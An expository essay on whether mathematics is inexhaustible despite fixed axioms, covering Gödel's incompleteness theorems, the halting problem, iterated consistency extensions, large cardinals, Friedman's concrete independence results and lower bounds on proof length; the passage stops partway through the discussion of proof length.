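# Mathematics as an inexhaustible domain with fixed rules

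## What would it mean for a subject with fixed rules never to run out?

Mathematics is the study of what follows from stated assumptions about numbers, sets, shapes and other abstract objects. Nearly all of it rests on a list of assumptions short enough to print on one page, yet several logicians and physicists have called the subject inexhaustible. Whether they are right, and in what sense, affects how much a reasoner could gain from being more capable, whether that reasoner is a human mathematician or one of the AI systems that settled well-known open problems in 2026.

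Short rules do not by themselves make a subject deep. In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first with three in a row wins. The game has 765 different positions, not counting rotations and reflections. A patient person can solve it by working backwards. They label every finished board with its result, then step back one move at a time, giving each position the best result that the player to move can force. No game lasts more than nine moves, so this process eventually reaches the empty board, which is labelled "draw". A program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972 plays perfectly from a list of eight priorities, beginning with "complete a row if you can". A player who follows the list never loses.

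Larger games differ from tic-tac-toe only in size. Computers have established that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to label each one as a win, loss or draw, but their number is finite, so a perfect way to play exists even though nobody knows it. Headroom is the distance between the best performance so far and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom left, while chess still has a limited amount.

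### Rules that fit on a page

To compare mathematics with a game, one has to say what its rules are. Feferman (2006), in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, defines a formal system as a language with axioms and rules of inference. The language consists of a list of symbols and a test for which strings of symbols count as sentences. Axioms are sentences that need no proof, and rules of inference allow certain steps from existing sentences to new ones. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Feferman also requires that a computer be able, at least in principle, to check which sentences are axioms and which steps obey the rules, and this condition matters most here.

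Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, makes a good small example. Write S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of the axioms fix what addition means: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). An axiom with particular numbers in place of its letters is also a permitted line, and one rule of inference lets equals replace equals. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then takes three lines:

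1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, replacing S0 + 0 in line 1 by S0, as line 2 allows.

PA deals only with whole numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) covers almost everything else by treating every mathematical object as a set: 0 is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only member is 0, 2 is the set whose members are 0 and 1, and so on. ZF has six single axioms and two templates for producing more. Sets with the same members are the same set. Any two sets are both members of some set. The members of a set's members form a set, and so do all the subsets of a set. An infinite set exists, and no chain of sets, each a member of the one before, continues forever. One template lets a mathematician form a set from the members of an existing set that meet some condition. The other lets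 a mathematician replace each member of a set with something else and collect the results into a set. Each template yields infinitely many axioms, one per condition, but a program can recognise all of them, which is all Feferman's definition requires. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF gives ZFC.

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel remarked in 1931 that two systems then in use, including ZF, covered every method of proof that mathematicians used. *Physics of complex systems* (2022) reproduces the passage. Speaking in 2006, Feferman saw no evidence that the mathematics in physics would ever need anything stronger than ZF.

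Early set theorists assumed that any condition defines a set. Bertrand Russell then considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is, as the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein recounts to Wolchover in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*. ZF avoids this contradiction because its template for picking out members only forms subsets of sets that already exist.

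A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Suppose a system proves both A and not-A. From A it follows that "A or B" holds for any sentence B, and from "A or B" and not-A it follows that B holds. Every sentence is then a theorem, so the answer to "can this system prove B?" is always yes, which leaves even less to work out than in tic-tac-toe. Any claim that mathematics is inexhaustible therefore presupposes that its axioms are consistent.

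Checking whether a proof follows the rules takes no judgement, so software can do it. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) verify each step of a proof written in their own language and reject the proof if any step breaks a rule. In Lean, the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be a single word, "rfl", which instructs Lean to compute both sides and compare them. Lean's built-in rules come from type theory, a different foundation from ZF, but they serve the same purpose. A person still has to read the formal statement, because the checker cannot determine whether it expresses the question its author had in mind.

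Checking a proof is routine, then. Finding one is another matter, and the rules give little warning of how hard it will be. Feferman writes out two sentences in the language of arithmetic, where ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists":

(∀n)(∃m)(n < m & Prime(m))

(∀n)(∃m)(n < m & Prime(m) & Prime(m + 2))

The first sentence means that there are infinitely many primes, and Euclid's *Elements* contains a short proof of this. The second adds the condition that m + 2 is also prime. This is the twin prime conjecture, and nobody knew whether it was true when Feferman spoke in 2006.

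### A machine that lists every theorem

In a sense, a machine can already do all of this mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described a minimal model of a computer, now called a Turing machine, which has a finite table of states and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. For each combination of state and symbol, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A machine with one state and the entry "on a blank square, write 1, move right, stay in this state" writes 1s forever on a blank tape. If "halt" replaces "stay in this state", it stops after one step. Logicians treat these machines as the exact meaning of "mechanical", as does Barcsák (2025) in *The Ethics of Logic*. On this definition, some Turing machine can do whatever a person could do by following a fixed recipe with enough paper and time.

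In a 1951 lecture, Gödel counted a system of axioms and rules as well defined only if, in effect, a Turing machine could write out all the consequences of its axioms, one after another. A Polish journal printed the lecture in translation as *O pewnych zasadnicznych twierdzeniach dotyczących podstaw matematyki i wnioskach z nich płynących* (2018).

A program can list every theorem of the system. It goes through every possible text in the system's alphabet, starting with texts of one symbol, then two, then three, and runs the proof checker on each. Whenever a text is a proof, the program prints its last line. Every theorem has a proof of finite length, so the program eventually prints it.

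Even a short proof can take the machine an extremely long time to reach. The three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 has 31 symbols, counting a separator between lines. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, the machine would have to try more than 10^39 shorter texts first. At a billion texts a second, this would take over a trillion times the present age of the universe.

However fast the list is produced, watching it can confirm that a sentence is a theorem but not that it isn't one. Every theorem eventually appears, but if a sentence hasn't appeared yet, the watcher can't tell whether it will appear later or never. A tic-tac-toe player, by contrast, can look up any position and read off the answer.

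### Why no program can do better

No program can avoid the wait by examining each sentence and reporting whether it will ever appear, if it has to be right about every sentence. This follows from Turing's work on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. A short argument shows that no program can decide this for all programs.

Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes, printing "yes" if P halts on that input and "no" if P runs forever. We can use H to write a program D that takes the text of a program P and checks whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops at once.

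If D halts when run on its own text, H must have printed "no", which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have printed "yes", which was also wrong. So H fails on at least one case, and since the argument doesn't depend on how H works, every candidate fails. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with programs down the side and their texts along the top, the diagonal shows what each program does when run on its own text, and D is built to do the opposite.

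The result extends to theorems. If a program halts, a step-by-step record of its run can serve as the core of a proof in PA that it halts. If PA proves no false statements of this kind, then "P halts" is a theorem of PA exactly when P halts. A program that could decide whether any given statement is a theorem of PA would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same reasoning applies to ZF.

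A finite table can settle every position in tic-tac-toe, but no program of any size can settle every question about what follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem rules out a single method that handles every case, but it doesn't rule out answering any particular question. Many programs obviously halt, many others obviously don't, and a better method may well handle cases the last one couldn't.

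### How a test runs out when its subject does not

The same mathematics explains why full marks on a test mean less than they seem to. In any finite list of programs, say a hundred, each program either halts or does not, so a correct list of answers exists, and so does a trivial program that prints it. Someone might find that program by deep analysis or by luck, and the score would be the same. Every fixed test of this kind can be passed this way, but no single program can pass them all.

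An examination with sixty problems has a maximum score of sixty. Once the best systems score 58 or 59, the test is a saturated benchmark, meaning that the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the systems. A reasoner who could solve problems a hundred times harder would also score sixty. The test then has almost no room for higher scores, but this doesn't show how much is left to solve in the subject. A new examination with harder problems might begin to show that.

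It is not obvious how to define headroom for mathematics as a whole, because the definition requires a best possible performance and no program achieves a perfect score on everything. We can measure headroom only against a chosen benchmark. The Busy Beaver numbers, which record how long small Turing machines can run before halting, are an especially hard one.

### Who has called mathematics inexhaustible, and what they meant

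Gödel used the word "inexhaustibility" in his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951. Barcsák quotes Gödel's English phrase for the basic fact behind his results, the "incompletability or inexhaustibility of mathematics". Gödel based this on his incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

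In a 1978 lecture at New York University, which Today in Science History's *Kurt Gödel Quotes* excerpts, the physicist Freeman Dyson credited Gödel with proving that "the world of pure mathematics is inexhaustible", and hoped that the physical world would turn out the same way. Dyson repeated the claim about mathematics in his book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), in a sentence that the blog post *kurt godel and philosophy of mathematics* (2021) quotes. The logician Torkel Franzén's book *Inexhaustibility* (2003) starts from the point that anyone who recognises a system of axioms as correct can extend it by adding the statement that the system is consistent.

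All three had in mind a need for new axioms. That fits oddly with a subject whose rules are fixed, because it implies that the rules will change. Feferman made a different point in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in July 2004, in answer to a review by Dyson. He wrote that whatever system mathematicians adopt has a potential infinity of provable statements, and that at any moment people have established only finitely many of them. He thought this mattered much more in practice than the need for new axioms, since progress had mostly come from ingenuity with accepted principles and seldom from new ones. Dyson accepted the correction and thanked Feferman for showing that one does not need Gödel's theorem to believe science inexhaustible.

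Feferman's letter cites a theorem that provable statements never run out, which is certain but matters very little on its own. It also observes that ingenuity keeps producing worthwhile results. This is a judgement about the history of mathematics up to 2004, and nobody has proved that the pattern must continue.

### Three claims under one word

Calling mathematics "inexhaustible" implies, first, that its supply of questions is unlimited. Simpson (2017), in *Foundations of mathematics*, explains Aristotle's distinction between an actual infinity, a completed endless totality, and a potential infinity, a process that can always go on. Only the potential kind is necessary here, meaning that something always remains to be proved. That requirement is easy to meet. Sums of two whole numbers never run out, though a method taught in school answers all of them. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a more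 powerful method, which settles, in principle, every statement about whole numbers built from addition without multiplication. So a subject can have endless theorems and still be finished, in the sense that nobody needs a new idea to decide any of them.

A stronger claim is that greater ability always lets a reasoner answer more of the questions. This would be false if one method could answer them all, but Turing's argument about the halting problem rules out such a method for mathematics as a whole. The claim would also be false if, beyond some point, the remaining questions could be answered only by brute search, so that progress required faster computers rather than better ideas, or could not be answered by anything that could exist. Turing's argument does not rule out either of these possibilities.

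A further claim is that the answers stay worth having. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a mind that has collected every deep insight, then every shallow one, until the only thrill left is learning that 845 × 109 = 92,105. That fact is true and may be new to the person who works it out, but it is hard to care about. Yudkowsky doubts that insights run out like this and thinks Gödel's results suggest otherwise, though only by loose analogy. A commenter on the essay was less hopeful, and could not see why solving the n-th random mathematical problem should be better than carving the n-th table leg. Carving table legs is the pastime of a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has made more than 162,000 of them.

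AI researchers have faced a similar difficulty in defining a system that never stops producing interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. A stream of random digits stays unpredictable forever but contains nothing to learn. A stream of sums teaches only addition, which a child can master. Mathematics clearly offers more than either, but a fact can be both new to an observer and learnable without being worth learning.

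## Does incompleteness make mathematics inexhaustible?

Gödel's argument for inexhaustibility starts from his two incompleteness theorems of 1931. They apply to any formal system T that contains PA, either directly or through a translation, as ZF does. Feferman's *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics* gives the exact conditions. The first theorem states that if T is consistent, there is a true sentence G about whole numbers that T cannot prove. If T is also 1-consistent, T cannot refute G either, so G is independent of T. The second theorem states that a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), a sentence of arithmetic expressing that T is consistent.

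Some sentences, such as "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes", assert that there is a number with a property that a program can check. T is 1-consistent if every such sentence it proves is true. This condition is slightly stronger than consistency, since a system can prove a falsehood without contradicting itself. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later showed that the extra strength is unnecessary by finding a different sentence that is independent of T as long as T is consistent.

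The other conditions do matter. If a system has addition but not multiplication, Presburger's method can decide every statement in it. In an inconsistent system, every statement can be proved. Taking every true sentence about whole numbers as an axiom would make them all provable, but no program could recognise the axioms, so the result would not be a formal system.

### Turning proofs into numbers

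Gödel began by giving each symbol a number. Suppose 0 gets 1, S gets 2 and = gets 3. The sentence S0 = S0 becomes the sequence 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. Gödel turned such a sequence into a single number by using its entries as the exponents of successive primes: 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7² × 11¹ = 808,500. Factorising 808,500 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number in the same way.

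With sentences and proofs numbered, "y is the number of a proof in T of sentence number x" is a relation between two whole numbers that a program can check. Gödel showed that the language of PA can express relations like this using only addition and multiplication, and that PA can verify each particular case. "Sentence number x has no proof in T" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, like a statement about primes.

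The next step is a diagonal argument, like the one about the halting problem. A formula with a gap in it, such as "x is even", has a number n, and we can put n into the gap. Let d(n) be the number of the resulting sentence. Let B be the formula "the sentence with number d(x) has no proof in T", and let b be B's number. Putting b into B's gap gives the sentence "the sentence with number d(b) has no proof in T", which we call G. Since G comes from putting b into the formula numbered b, d(b) is G's own number. So G is true exactly when T does not prove G, and PA can prove this equivalence.

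Suppose T proves G. Some number codes the proof, and a calculation in T verifies this, so T also proves that G has a proof. That statement is equivalent to not-G, so T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G, so G is true. Now suppose that a consistent T proves not-G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, so T is not 1-consistent.

For the second theorem, Gödel noticed that PA itself can carry out the first half of this argument, so PA proves that if Con(T), then G. If T could prove Con(T), it could also prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

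The second theorem also places a condition on how Con(T) describes the axioms. According to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Feferman, the consistency of the same infinite set of axioms can be expressed in ways that are not equivalent, and this problem led him to his dissertation. For example, a description could count something as an axiom of PA only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it on the list. If PA is consistent, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. Yet PA can prove that the axioms it describes never conflict, because the description leaves out any that would. This does not contradict the second theorem, which requires a description that a program could use to list the axioms, because no program could use this one.

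### Adding consistency, again and again

Somebody who believes the axioms of PA has good reason to believe Con(PA), since true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, and so can add Con(PA) as a new axiom. Let T₀ be PA, T₁ be T₀ plus Con(T₀), T₂ be T₁ plus Con(T₁), and so on. Each new system proves something the previous one could not, and no system in the sequence proves its own consistency.

The series continues even after infinitely many steps. The axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can be combined into one system, T_ω, where ω is the first ordinal number after all the finite ones. A program can list these axioms, so Gödel's theorems apply to T_ω too, and the next system is T_ω plus Con(T_ω). The series then goes through stages ω + 2, ω + 3 and eventually ω + ω, and more stages follow.

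This makes mathematics inexhaustible in one sense, since any formal system that contains PA and proves only truths can be extended to one that proves more truths. But a short program can print Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on forever, and this takes no more insight than printing sums. The sequence of theories would be far more interesting if it eventually proved things that mathematicians wanted to know.

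Turing investigated this in 1939 in his work on "ordinal logics". He considered statements that every number has some property a program can check. Fermat's last theorem has this form, and so does Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Turing proved that for any true statement of this kind, some version of the series proves it by stage ω + 1.

This doesn't get around incompleteness, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. To write Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, one has to choose a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and many programs print the same list. A simplified version of Turing's trick shows how much can be hidden in that choice. Suppose a program prints the axioms of T_ω, but before each one it tests another even number greater than 2 to see whether it is the sum of two primes. If a test fails, the program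 prints "0 = 1" as an axiom. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would therefore make the program's output inconsistent, so adding to T_ω the statement that this output is consistent gives a system that proves the conjecture almost at once.

Nobody can learn from this proof that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The new axiom is safe to accept only if the program prints the axioms of T_ω and nothing else, and knowing that requires already knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing saw this problem himself and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value".

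In 1962, Feferman added stronger axioms at each step. For every formula A, these state that for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n) is true. Logicians call this uniform reflection. It includes Con(T), because one case is that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount that Turing had expected a weaker kind of reflection to reach every truth of arithmetic. Feferman proved that Turing's version does not, but that uniform reflection does, in at most ω^(ω^(ω+1)) steps.

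Feferman's proof imitates a rule for concluding that A holds for every number from separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without end. No finite reasoner could follow this rule. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman reproduced its effect, in the case where a program generates all the separate proofs, by repeating reflection along a carefully selected series of stages.

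The selection again depends on prior knowledge, because Feferman's construction uses descriptions of axioms that one can recognise as harmless only if one already knows that the target sentence is true. Pakhomov and colleagues also found much smaller bounds. If one allows any computable ordering of the stages, a true sentence of the same form as the twin prime conjecture needs at most ω + 1 steps. Turing had hoped that the number of steps might measure how deep a theorem is. These results rule that out unless one first fixes a natural way of describing the stages, and there is still no precise definition of "natural".

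Feferman showed that some paths through the extensions prove every truth of arithmetic. No program can generate such a path, since the result would be a complete formal system. Walsh notes that identifying one is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic themselves, so the path is no use as a guide to them.

### Could a mind do what a machine cannot?

If no program can find the right path, perhaps a human mathematician can. Gödel took up this question in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, and Feferman examines his answer in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, by which he meant that no proof the mind could conceive would settle them.

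Suppose some Turing machine could print exactly the statements that humans could ever prove. Those statements would then be the theorems of some formal system T. If T is consistent and contains PA, then Con(T) is true and no human could ever prove it. Con(T) doesn't look like a normal mathematical problem, but Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich later showed how to turn any such sentence into the claim that some polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers, and nine unknowns are always enough.

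Gödel's two options could both be true, but the first can't hold for a computer program that works alone. Everything it will ever prove is the output of a Turing machine, so if it accepts PA and stays consistent, there is some truth about whole numbers that it will never prove. Another program with one more axiom can prove that truth immediately. The limit applies to each machine separately and doesn't identify a question that no machine can answer.

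Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he knew he had not proved it. He conceded in a footnote that brain science might one day show that the brain is a Turing machine. The other option is that absolutely unsolvable questions exist, but the logician Rachael Alvir told Wolchover that mathematical results alone cannot show whether they do. The incompleteness theorems only produce a sentence that a given system can neither prove nor disprove, and a larger system may settle it.

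In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove what Gödel had only believed, that no machine can fully model the mind. He argued that any machine proposed as a model of the mind corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a sentence G which the machine cannot prove. Since we can see that G is true, he concluded, we can do something the machine can't. Paul Benacerraf and Hilary Putnam objected that we see this only if we know the system is consistent. We can prove only "if Con(T), then G", and the machine can prove that too. Lucas replied that a self-conscious mind may properly assert its own consistency, and can even decide to be consistent by withdrawing one side of any contradiction it finds.

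This reply seems weak. Resolving to fix contradictions is a good policy for a mathematician, but it does not prove that none will remain. The physicist Roger Penrose made a more modest claim in 1994, that mathematicians do not establish truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound. They might still use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know. Penrose then offered a new argument for a stronger conclusion. The logicians Stewart Shapiro and Per Lindström analysed and criticised this argument in detail.

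Feferman thought it "hubris" to suppose that mathematics alone could determine what mathematicians can or cannot do. It is unclear what "everything the human mind can prove" refers to, since no individual lives long enough to prove infinitely many theorems, and humanity probably won't last long enough either. The argument also depends on people being able to understand sentences of unlimited length, and it compares people with machines that have unlimited time and memory. Feferman asked whether even an idealised mathematician who corrected every mistake could know with mathematical certainty that no contradiction remained.

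Feferman also thought the debate had confused how a mind works with the complete list of what it could prove. Linguists draw a similar distinction between how speakers form sentences and the set of all possible sentences. A mathematician could follow fixed rules and still have choices to make at every step. Feferman doubted that PA or ZF could be those rules, because each has a fixed vocabulary and mathematicians keep inventing concepts. He suggested a finite list of "open-ended" principles instead. The principle of induction, for example, is that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA restricts induction to properties that can be expressed in its symbols, while Feferman would allow any property that mathematicians come to understand.

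### Are the rules still fixed?

Feferman's suggestion gives a way to reconcile fixed rules with a need for new axioms. Suppose we add to PA a new word, "true", and axioms that define truth for the sentences of PA. If we allow induction on statements containing this word, we can prove that the axioms of PA are true and that each step of a proof preserves truth, so every theorem of PA is true and PA is consistent. This is the same principle of induction applied to a larger vocabulary. In a 1931 footnote, Gödel similarly attributed incompleteness to the possibility of always moving to a higher type of object, such as sets of the objects one began with.

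Set theory is harder to reconcile in this way. Two infinite sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. The real numbers form a larger set than the whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no set has a size in between. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute CH if ZFC is consistent. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it either.

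Gödel had expected this and proposed looking for new axioms. His candidates were what set theorists now call large cardinal axioms, which state that extremely large sets exist. The simplest states that there is an inaccessible cardinal. Roughly, this means that everything one can build with the operations of ZFC fits inside a single set, from which one can then build more. Since all the axioms of ZFC hold within that set, its existence implies that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that such a set exists. Larger cardinals give stronger axioms, so this is another endless series, though each new step takes more thought than adding Con(T).

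These axioms have not settled CH, which is independent of every plausible large cardinal axiom proposed so far. In a panel discussion that became *Does mathematics need new axioms?* (2000) by Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, Feferman argued that CH is "inherently vague". On this view, nobody has a definite enough idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers for CH to be true or false. He pointed out that CH was not among the seven open problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

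The philosopher Penelope Maddy replied that set theorists don't need to decide whether CH has a predetermined answer, and should ask instead whether a new axiom serves the goals of their subject. Mathematicians adopted the axiom of choice for this kind of reason, while the philosophical argument about it continued. Maddy also pointed to the axiom that there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a much larger kind of cardinal, which settles questions about definable sets of real numbers that had been open for most of a century. Feferman asked who decides the goals and why meeting them should justify an axiom.

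I don't expect agreement soon, because a rival axiom answers many of the same questions differently. The axiom of constructibility restricts the universe to sets definable step by step from earlier ones. It implies CH and settles almost every other question set theorists ask, but it rules out the larger of the large cardinals. Set theorists mostly reject it as too restrictive. Harvey Friedman, a logician on the same panel, thought it would suit ordinary mathematicians very well, since they would rather have fewer set-theoretic complications. Which axioms are restrictive is also open to dispute. The philosopher Barton describes a way of making the universe of sets as large as possible on which the large cardinal axioms count as restrictive.

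The situation is much more orderly for whole numbers. Adding either CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems of arithmetic. More generally, the axiom systems that mathematicians have found reasons to study can be ordered by strength, even when they contradict each other about sets. Each system proves all the arithmetic that the weaker ones prove, and usually more. Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel's observation that no natural way of strengthening the axioms has led to a disagreement about arithmetic. If this continues, new axioms will reveal more of a single arithmetic, and mathematicians will not have to choose between rival versions.

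Logicians don't know why the systems can be ranked in a single order of strength. They can construct artificial systems that don't fit the ranking, using self-referential tricks like Gödel's. The pattern holds only for "natural" systems, and "natural" is the same undefined word that caused trouble for Turing's series. Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion caused by having too few examples.

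### Has ordinary mathematics run into the gaps?

Gödel's sentence G is a logician's invention, and few mathematicians would have asked about it. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found an example closer to ordinary mathematics. Suppose every group of n numbers from 1 to m is given one of r colours. Frank Ramsey had proved that for any size k, if m is large enough, some set of at least k of these numbers has all its groups of n in the same colour. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the set must have at least as many members as the value of its smallest member, so a set whose smallest member is 12 must have at least 12 members. The new statement is true, because it follows from a standard theorem about infinite sets. But it also implies Con(PA), so PA cannot prove it.

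Mathematicians lose little here, because they were never restricted to PA. Friedman has spent more than fifty years looking for equally concrete statements that ZFC cannot settle. *Comments on Feferman on Hellman* (Friedman, 2006) describes a family of 6,561 related statements about functions and infinite sets of whole numbers. Friedman proved that large cardinals are necessary and sufficient to settle all of them. All but twelve of the statements are easy, and those twelve are the same up to symmetry.

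Feferman found this suspicious, since almost any change to the pattern of letters in the exceptional statement made the difficulty disappear. Friedman answered that he had claimed only that the whole family was natural, not the single statement, and that famous mathematicians had independently called the classification "beautiful". He also recalled that Feferman had earlier called one of Friedman's finite statements unnatural and had later partly withdrawn the criticism.

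A more recent example uses only rational numbers and their order. It concerns lists of k rational numbers between 0 and k, where k is a whole number. A set S of such lists is an emulator of a set E if the entries of any two lists in S have the same relative order as the entries of some two lists in E. An emulator is maximal if it would no longer be an emulator after adding any other list. It is stable if membership doesn't change under certain shifts of whole-number entries. When k is 2, for instance, the pair (p, 1) must belong to S exactly when (p, 2) does, for every p below 1. Friedman (2018) announced in *Tangible Incompleteness/1* that the statement "every finite set of lists has a stable maximal emulator" is independent of ZFC. According to Friedman, it is equivalent to the consistency of certain large cardinals.

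The full argument has been slow to appear. Friedman's 2018 chapter *Concrete Mathematical Incompleteness* left the proof that strong axioms are necessary to a forthcoming book. In 2025, his web page of *Downloadable Manuscripts* still listed a book in preparation, and he was posting parts of the chapter on necessity as late as April.

Feferman argued that even if the proofs are all correct, mathematics doesn't need large cardinals, because Friedman's statements follow from the 1-consistency of the large cardinal axioms, and one can accept that without accepting that the cardinals exist. Friedman replied that the two assumptions are practically equivalent for proving statements of this kind, and that working directly with the cardinals makes the proofs far more elegant. Both points seem right to me. Feferman's matters more for whether the rules are changing, since accepting 1-consistency only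 adds a belief about whole numbers. But he also asked why anyone would trust the 1-consistency of axioms they don't believe, and he didn't settle that question.

Most mathematicians work without any of this. Gödel estimated in 1951 that 99.9% of the mathematics of his day used only the first three levels of an endless hierarchy of sets. Feferman thought the second level was enough for most of it, and he conjectured that a system no stronger than PA covers all the mathematics that science currently applies. He knew of no case in which a problem that concerns only whole numbers, and that mathematicians were already trying to solve, had been shown to be independent of PA or a stronger system. Fermat's last theorem was an obvious candidate for independence until mathematicians proved it. He also named the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain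 check.

It is also odd to hope to show that a claim of this form is independent, because doing so would show that the claim is true. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, PA could verify a counterexample by calculation, so a proof that PA cannot refute the conjecture would also prove the conjecture. Feferman remarked that only a logician would then care whether PA can prove it.

At a 2006 meeting for Gödel's centenary, the logician Angus Macintyre said that Gödel's work had affected mathematics "very very little". Friedman (2006), in *Godel Centenary Meeting 3*, agreed that it had done little for the working mathematician, "but little YET". He argued elsewhere that mathematics is very young and that the questions people have come across so far are an accident of history. In 2000 he had predicted that within twenty years a rich body of results would lead mathematicians to treat large cardinals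 as new axioms. That hasn't happened, and ZFC remains the standard.

Friedman's forecast was always about questions mathematicians had not yet asked. Even in 2000, he thought it reasonable to expect that ZFC could settle every open problem already stated in the discrete mathematics literature. If so, those problems were hard for some reason other than missing axioms.

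## Does difficulty have a limit within one set of axioms?

A problem that ZFC can settle may still be out of reach, because its shortest proof may be too long to find or even to write down. There is no general way to calculate in advance how much work it could take to prove a provable statement, as there is for the complete analysis of a finite game such as chess.

### No formula for the length of a proof

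PA has infinitely many theorems but only finitely many proofs with fewer than a million symbols, so all but finitely many of its theorems need longer proofs. But nearly all of those theorems also take more than a million symbols to state, so it is more informative to compare the length of a proof with the length of the statement it proves.

Suppose somebody had a function f, which a program can calculate, such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols. This function may grow as fast as we like. The following program would then decide whether a sentence A is a theorem of PA:

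1. Count the symbols in A and calculate f of that number.
2. Run the proof checker on every text with fewer symbols than the result.
3. If one of these texts is a proof of A, print "theorem". Otherwise, print "not a theorem".

The program always stops, because it has only finitely many texts to check. It is always right, because any theorem would have a proof among those texts. But Alonzo Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can always correctly decide whether a statement is a theorem, so no such f exists. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, apply this argument to any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, which includes ZFC. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, give a machine-checked proof of Church's theorem in Lean for every consistent system that contains a certain fragment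 of PA.

So if f(n) is 2^n, some theorem of n symbols has no proof shorter than 2^n symbols, and the same holds for any faster-growing function that a program can calculate. Calude and Staiger also show that no program can pick out exactly the theorems whose proofs are this long. The result doesn't apply to Presburger's arithmetic of addition or to elementary Euclidean geometry. Each has a decision method, so a program can identify the theorems of n symbols, search for a proof of each, and report the length of the longest proof it found.

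Even in PA and ZFC, difficulty, measured by the length of the shortest proof, is limited for theorems of any given length. There are only finitely many theorems of n symbols, and each has a shortest proof, so these shortest proofs have a maximum length. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) derives an upper bound from the Busy Beaver numbers. A program that searches for a proof of a statement A and stops when it finds one can be written as a Turing machine. If it runs longer than any halting machine with the same number of states, it will never stop, so A has no proof. The maximum is a definite number for every n, but no program can compute it, or any upper bound on it, for all n.

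A theorem can require a long proof without being deep. Calude and Staiger build on a 1976 result by Juris Hartmanis about theorems that are "trivially true" but have very long proofs. For any computable function f, there is an infinite family of theorems that a program can recognise with a modest amount of memory, m, but whose shortest proofs have at least f(m) symbols. In some of these families, each theorem states that a particular program never halts. Anyone who knows why the recognising program is correct can accept each theorem after a short calculation. The proofs are long because the formal system does not allow a short proof based on that knowledge.

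### A short sentence with an enormous proof

A variation on Gödel's sentence G, which Chow (2020) calls an "old trick" in *Complexity of proofs*, gives a concrete example. Let L be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in PA shorter than 10^100 symbols". The diagonal construction that produced G also turns L into a statement about whole numbers.

Suppose PA had a proof of L with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Then L would be false. A calculation in PA would also verify that this text is a proof of L, so PA would prove not-L as well and be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, L has no proof that short, and L is true.

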